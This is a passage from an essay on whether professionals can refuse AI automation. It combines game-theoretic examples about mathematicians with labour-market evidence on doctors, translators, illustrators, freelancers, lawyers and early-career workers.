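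Tasmin concedes that mathematicians could lie about using AI, so the penalty would have to be larger. If the profession caught one user in four, the penalty would have to exceed 12 units to have the same effect on people who weigh the odds of being caught. A penalty that large might mean the end of a career. Tasmin accepts that a worldwide ban is unlikely to succeed.

A weaker proposal is to limit how many papers a person may publish each year, which would reduce the advantage of adopting alone, say from 13 to 9. Anna would then do best by refusing if Boris refuses, but she would still do best by adopting if he adopts. Mutual refusal can last as long as each trusts the other, but a rumour of cheating could end it.

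Weinreich's reserved posts raise the payoff for refusing. Suppose Anna's payoff when she refuses and Boris adopts rises from 3 to 7. She would then rather refuse than adopt with him and get 6, while Boris would still prefer adopting, at 13, to refusing with her, at 10. One would adopt and the other wouldn't, which fits Weinreich's modest hope, in the passage Tasmin quotes, that human mathematicians may persist as a minority. Reserving posts also requires only that departments decide whom to hire, which they already do.

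Suppose instead that when both adopt AI, they understand more and enjoy the work more, and each gets 12 instead of 6. Both still adopt, for the same reason as before, but each is now 2 units better off than if both had refused, so a binding ban would harm them. An observer who knew only that every mathematician had adopted AI could not tell whether adoption had left them better or worse off.

Much of the dispute is about this number. Avigad and Barak think a profession that adopts AI carefully could get 12, while Tasmin thinks it will get 6 or worse. Tasmin also objects, regardless of the numbers in the table, that using the models strengthens an industry that endangers everyone. The first essay allowed that a field might vote to use AI to attack a famous problem, but the second says this would be wrong even if most of the field agreed.

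The example's simplifications mostly make refusal look easier than it is. Anna and Boris can talk to each other, but thousands of mathematicians in competing departments and countries cannot easily reach an agreement or notice who breaks it. A rule for Anna and Boris also would not bind the start-up founder. The table leaves out the users of mathematics, who may gain when Anna and Boris work harder for less. New York's typographers solved a similar problem for twenty years because one union could speak for all of them and stop the presses. Mathematicians have journals, prizes and hiring committees, but no organization that can bind them all to an agreement.

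Tasmin points out that young researchers can exert some control by leaving. Tasmin says many will do so if the job becomes reading what machines write, and warns established mathematicians that they will be left with the consequences. A university might respond to this threat if it still needed the researchers, but if it had begun to doubt that it needed so many, their departure would reduce the number it had to lay off.

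### Doctors as employees

A doctor who owns her practice buys the software, decides when to use it and keeps part of any saving. A doctor who works for a hospital system may make only the decisions about each patient. Both have the same training and licence, so as doctors have moved from owning practices to working for employers, their control over machines has changed while their skill has not.

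In the United States, physicians have moved rapidly from physician-owned practices to employment by hospitals and other companies. The American Medical Association's surveys found that 60.1% of physicians worked in practices wholly owned by physicians in 2012, and 42.2% in 2024. The Physicians Advocacy Institute, using different data, counted 77.6% as employees of hospitals, health systems or other companies at the start of 2024, up from 62.2% five years earlier. Both measures show the same trend, but their figures differ, partly because a doctor can be an employee of a practice that other doctors own.

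An employer can make it harder for a doctor to refuse a program without taking away her right to refuse it. Suppose a hospital expects each radiologist to read 50 scans a day. It buys a program that drafts the reports, finds that most of the staff now read 75, and raises the target to 75. A radiologist may still write her reports unaided, but she has to meet the new target. California's new protection for clinical judgement would not obviously help her, because the hospital has changed how many reports she must produce without telling her what to conclude about any patient.

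Owners face pressure too. Two independent practices competing for a hospital's contract are in much the same position as Anna and Boris, and the one that refuses the program may lose the work. But an owner can choose to read, say, 50 scans a day and accept a smaller income, while an employee would need a manager's permission.

### Do employers want AI because it cannot refuse?

The writer Cory Doctorow argues that professionals' power to refuse orders is central to why companies buy AI. A doctor may refuse to discharge a patient who is still ill, and a lawyer must refuse to file a claim she knows to be false. Their professions can punish them if they obey such orders. Managers, he says, dislike employees who can refuse in this way, and AI companies offer them a substitute that follows instructions. On this view, the powers in the third premise are one reason employers want to replace the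 people who hold them.

In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a 2025 talk, Doctorow argues that a machine can replace workers without being good enough to do their jobs, as long as a salesman persuades their employer that it is. His example is radiology. A hospital could pay for a program that gives its radiologists a second opinion, which would cost more and catch more tumours. He expects the seller to suggest instead that the hospital dismiss nine out of ten radiologists and keep the tenth to approve the program's findings and take the blame for its mistakes. Doctorow calls someone who assists a machine in this way a reverse centaur, because a centaur, in his terms, is a person whom a machine assists.

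The cost rule explains most of the same behaviour without assuming that employers want obedience. A hospital that could replace nine salaries of $520,000 would be interested even if all nine employees were docile. Companies have also been keen to automate call centres, where workers can refuse very little. To show that obedience matters separately, we would need cases in which employers chose a machine that cost more than the people it replaced, or automated the work of awkward professionals before that of equally expensive but compliant ones. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that managers may buy machines to weaken a union, which makes such a motive possible but doesn't show that it is common.

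A professional's ability to refuse also benefits the employer. Patients, insurers and courts trust a radiologist's report partly because she would not sign just anything the hospital wanted. If the hospital removed everyone who could refuse, it would have to carry the liability itself. AI systems also decline some requests because their developers train them to, so a hospital that buys one is also getting the developer's rules.

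So far, the evidence on radiologists goes against the prediction. Hospitals competed to hire them for most of a decade in which salesmen were offering software. Doctorow could reply, correctly, that the programs of that period could not plausibly do the whole job and that the law still required a doctor's signature. The prediction will therefore be properly tested only when the programs improve or the law changes.

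His argument is more persuasive when applied to the person who keeps the job. Suppose ten radiologists read 50 scans a day each, and a hospital keeps one of them to approve a program's reports on all 500. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she would have about 58 seconds per report. She may still refuse to sign any report she doubts, and her licence may require her to, but she would first have to find the mistake.

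## Customers who go elsewhere and beginners who are not hired

A hospital that uses a program to write radiology reports still needs a radiologist to sign them. Clients usually don't need a freelance translator's signature. She can refuse to use AI, and no employer will overrule her, but her clients can get their translations without her. According to the fourth premise, professionals' powers determine the outcome. Translators and illustrators test this premise well because they have long training and full discretion over their tools, but can't stop customers from going elsewhere.

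### Translators

Agencies pass much of the available work to freelance translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that many agencies have stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch. A machine produces the first version, and a freelancer checks and corrects it, which the trade calls post-editing. One large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made the change. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

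At $1.50 a minute, a subtitler has to work more than three times as fast to earn what she did before. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, says careful post-editing is two or three times harder than translating because he has to study both texts at once. A subtitler who works that carefully will lose most of her income, and if she speeds up enough to keep it, she will probably miss more mistakes.

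Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse to do post-editing. People with less skill and experience have taken the work, and more companies now publish machine translations without having a person check them. The refusals changed who was paid for the work, but apparently not how agencies produce translations. Pay fell when the machine took over the hardest part of the job, which is deciding how to convey a meaning in another language. Autor and Thompson's account of expertise predicts this drop in pay.

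Translators' share of US employment has fallen by almost 20% from its peak, and their typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. The number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

To find out how much of the longer decline machines had caused, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation program as an app. Translators' employment did worse in places where people used the app more. They found the same relationship using an instrumental variable, the method Caprettini and Voth used for threshing machines. A summary published by Convoco puts the effect at about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than expected without machine translation.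 These jobs were never created, so no translator was in a position to refuse to give them up.

Research on freelancers supports the same conclusion. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which Google Translate reduced translators' earnings but did not change their prices much, which suggests that they lost orders. A second study in the review compared translators with web developers between May 2022 and October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, web developers completed more work and earned more on average, while translators did not. Freelancers in both occupations could choose whether to use ChatGPT, so the difference more likely came from what clients could do without hiring them.

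### Illustrators

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, 85% of whom never used generative AI in their work. Even so, 54% of those surveyed said that it had reduced their income, and 90% said that it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

These percentages are probably too high for artists in general. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and told people the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They acknowledge that this may have attracted those with the strongest complaints. Surveys in Japan found lower percentages. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers had lost income to AI in the past year. In a survey of about 300 creators in the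 spring of 2026, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% had lost income to AI, mainly because companies placed fewer orders.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) tracked posts by artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool on Pixiv, a website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted significantly less, and viewers bookmarked their pictures less often. Illustrators who drew characters from series that attracted many AI images reduced their posting the most.

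Comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues explain that the pictures in a comic must match each other closely in style, which made the generator a weaker substitute. This technical limit protected comic artists, who were no freer than illustrators to refuse AI, and the protection will last only until image generators can keep a style consistent.

Some customers insist on human work. Jiang and colleagues found that artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with customers. Artists with formal jobs were more likely to report pressure to use AI. Many conventions ban AI art from the area where artists sell their work, and one illustrator said the spread of AI images had brought her more customers. A freelancer whose clients want human work can therefore refuse AI and prosper, but only while enough people will pay for art made by hand.

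Other customers gain from AI. Research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business found that AI-generated creative work was a substitute for human work, but the researchers did not think this justified a ban, given the benefits to consumers. To decide whether her work is automated, an illustrator would have to take those benefits away from people who never agreed to protect her income.

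### Clients who only mention AI

A client can also use AI as a bargaining point without using it to do the work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who sold design, software, marketing and writing online. Israt Jahan, who works in marketing, said that clients sometimes offered less than she asked, telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Under the cost rule, the price of the machine limits what the worker can charge, as long as the client believes the machine could do the job well enough.

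Another freelancer, Sajjad Hossain, described an unwritten rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025 people were charging one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and websites with ready-made templates. Like the Nottingham hosiers' agreements of 1811, the rule did not bind outsiders.

Hasan calls the freelancers' position an adoption bind. Each uses AI to stay ahead of the people it will replace, while competitors and clients with the same tools push down the price of the work, as in the example of Anna and Boris. Twenty-one of the 30 freelancers used AI, and none of them said their own use had lowered their prices. Hasan presents the bind as an idea to test.

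Larger studies support part of it. Hasan cites research showing that advertisements on a major freelancing platform for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell 21% relative to those for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for image work fell 17% after image generators arrived. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs.

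Clients still hire freelancers, but demand has fallen more for some kinds of work than for others. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared people's uses of ChatGPT with the work clients advertise on the platform Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, advertisements for content writing fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall, while those for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest. In 43 of 63 kinds of work, heavy use of ChatGPT went with a shrinking share of advertisements, or light use with a growing one. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI leaves plenty for freelancers to do, but they openly report the decline in advertisements for writing.

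### Patients and people in court

Doctors and lawyers have more legal protection than translators, but it seldom stops patients and litigants from handling problems on their own. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. It also said that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Many of these people could not have seen their doctor then, so the figures do not show how many appointments doctors lost.

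Patients can bypass a doctor, but the advice they get may be worse. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Those consulting the models often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A doctors' association cannot stop people from consulting language models at home, however good or bad the answers are.

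Many people in civil court already had no lawyer before chatbots were available. The National Center for State Courts, which studies American courts, found in 2015 that at least one side had no lawyer in about three-quarters of the civil cases it examined. A tenant who drafts her defence with a chatbot may therefore not be replacing a lawyer. She also takes on the risk that a lawyer would have carried. People without lawyers filed many of the court papers in which judges have found citations invented by AI.

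On Upwork, demand for legal work has grown. Chin and colleagues found that the share of all advertisements for contract and corporate law rose by 0.49 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the share for immigration law rose by 0.41. One possible reason is that people who draft a document with AI want a lawyer to check it. Similarly, a Bangladeshi developer told Hasan that software clients build 60% to 70% of a project with AI and then need an experienced programmer for the rest.

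Companies can also enter the market with a regulator's approval. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The system writes letters, some for as little as £2, and prepares papers for the small claims court. The client approves each step, and the system does not suggest case law, where the risk of invented material is high. Named solicitors are responsible for its work.

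The new firm needed a few willing solicitors and one regulator's approval, and other solicitors had no say. It may not have taken much work from them, since few businesses would pay a solicitor's normal fees to chase a debt of £500. If the same method spreads to larger claims, solicitors who refuse to use AI will be competing with a licensed firm that uses it.

| Field | What customers can do without the profession | What they generally still need it for |
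|---|---|---|
| Translation | Read or publish most texts | Certified translations for some official purposes |
| Illustration | Make a picture | Nothing by law |
| Law | Draft a contract or will, argue their own case | Having someone else argue for them, or representing a company in most US courts |
| Medicine | Find out what a symptom may mean, decide whether to seek care | Most prescriptions, scans and surgery |

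A state can remove tasks from the right-hand column without the profession's consent, as Utah did when it let an AI system renew prescriptions. Until that happens, patients may ask an AI about a rash instead of a doctor, but they still need the doctor for a prescription. Where customers need no permission to go elsewhere, the fourth premise is false for doctors and lawyers as well as translators.

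### Young workers in exposed jobs

People who have not yet entered an occupation also have no say in what its members decide. The main evidence on them comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares workers of different ages.

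Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers who had been in exposed jobs, there were now 89, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest:

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would otherwise have been. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the number aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

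The gap arose from hiring, not dismissals. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The four kinds of control, exit, voice, veto and discretion, all belong to people who already have the job. A graduate who is not hired cannot quit or complain to a manager, and she gets no severance pay, notice of new technology or vote in a union ballot.

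It is less certain that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms, which hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, but the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations stays almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points, after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Remote work, which makes beginners harder to train, explains little of the gap in these data, though other researchers using online profiles and job advertisements found that it explained much more.

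The estimate changes most, from 18 points to 9, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. If graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the lower figure is better. But AI may be especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

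Exposed occupations had also been through a boom and a decline before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points at the start of the pandemic and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. A return to normal does not explain the other 17.

The firms in the sample are larger than average, and national figures show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about young people in office jobs of that kind, but a poor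 guide to the size of the effect on the whole economy.

The best reason to suspect AI is that the losses depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers' employment fell where handing over tasks was common. It had no such link with using AI for help, and workers over 40 did slightly better where that use was common. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

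### Other countries and firms that adopt AI

The evidence from Europe is mixed. In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues used online résumé data to study large firms in the United States and the European Union up to October 2025. In both places the number of early-career workers fell after 2022, and it fell more in exposed groups. After they allowed for events that affected a whole firm, the declines were similar in size.

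*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. A study of existing employees could miss people whom firms never hired, but the paper found no effect for whole workplaces either. Most employers in exposed occupations had already introduced chatbots, so perhaps Danish employers used the tools differently, or the effects had yet to appear.

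In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used US résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, which is a more direct test than sorting occupations by exposure. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms relative to the others, mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to manage with fewer beginners may have been more likely to adopt it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare adopters with non-adopters because ADP had removed the firms' identities from the data.

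### Whether senior professionals choose for beginners

Suppose a partner in a small law firm pays an assistant $70,000 a year to do research and write first drafts. A program can do most of this for $10,000, and she can check its work herself, so when the assistant leaves she does not hire another. As an owner, she keeps the $60,000 difference. Professionals are commonly said to be free to decide when their work is automated. She has used that freedom, and a graduate she has never met, who may have the same degree and licence as she does, loses the chance of a job.

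In a software company, a senior programmer may benefit in the same way without making the decision, because a manager decides how many people to hire. Payroll records don't show who made the decision, so the evidence that beginners lose is much stronger than the evidence that senior staff choose not to hire them. Owners of practices probably do make that choice, while employed professionals are often just the people whose tasks AI has not yet taken over.

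Experienced workers tend to think that merit separates them from beginners. Sixteen of Hasan's 30 freelancers said that AI was replacing freelance work, and 11 of the 16 thought this was happening to other people, such as beginners, people who did simple tasks or workers in another field. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a marketing agency, said AI would replace "those who cannot do anything". But beginners usually cannot do much yet, and they learn by doing simple tasks.

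Employers have little reason to keep those tasks for her. If a firm loses $50,000 on a trainee in her first two years, it can recover the money only if she stays, and a rival that trained nobody can afford to offer her more. Each firm does better by leaving the training to others, although all of them will need experienced people later. If they hire too few beginners for long enough, experienced workers will become scarce and better paid, unless AI can do their work too by then. Today's seniors could then benefit from having fewer competitors as well as from the program.

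The record number of training places in American radiology shows that beginners do not lose out everywhere. In the fields that suit AI best, a worker's experience matters more than the field. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites a finding that demand rose for skilled freelancers in work such as machine-learning programming but fell for novices in the same kinds of work.

Young people who cannot enter one occupation may also enter another, as young women did when telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment among those aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. Employment in older age groups grew by as much as 11% over the same period. These figures count jobs and don't measure whether a graduate who trained as an accountant and now works in a shop considers that job a fair substitute.

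### Who can cope with losing a job

Workers who cannot decide whether their jobs are automated may still differ in how well they cope with losing them. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of this capacity for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce. The index has four parts: how much money workers could quickly draw on, how closely their skills match those that other jobs require, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and what share of them are 55 or older. They measured how far each occupation was from the average on each part, gave the four parts equal weight, and ranked the occupations by the result.

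Workers exposed to AI were generally better prepared than others to adapt to losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for that capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of these 6.1 million are women.

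| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Share of US workers with lower capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14% |

Professionals' most solid advantage is probably their greater capacity to adapt to losing a job. Savings let people spend longer looking for a suitable job, and a worker who can live for a year without pay can also afford to quit. But not all skilled workers have this advantage. Translators train for years and are among the workers in the country most exposed to automation, yet they rank close to receptionists in their capacity to adapt.

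A degree may make losing a job more expensive. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which pay fell by about 20% for displaced workers with a bachelor's degree, compared with 3% for those who had not finished high school, because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. Another study they cite found that education reduced the losses. We would expect the first result if part of a professional's pay is a rent that she cannot take to a new job.

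The index scores occupations, so it doesn't show differences between the people in them. A typical software developer has savings, but a 23-year-old who has just finished a computing degree may have only debts. In the standard version, a high share of older workers also lowers an occupation's score, but there is no similar adjustment for beginners. Some of the young people in the ADP study would therefore belong to occupations that score well, though they have little of the money or experience that the score reflects.

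Manning and Aguirre based the index mostly on research into isolated job losses, such as those from a plant closure. An accountant whose firm closes can apply to others. But if AI reduces demand for accountants, analysts and administrators everywhere, her skills may transfer easily to jobs that are also disappearing. Displaced clerks might then move into child care, to use Manning and Aguirre's example, and existing child care workers would face more competition for work that AI had hardly touched.
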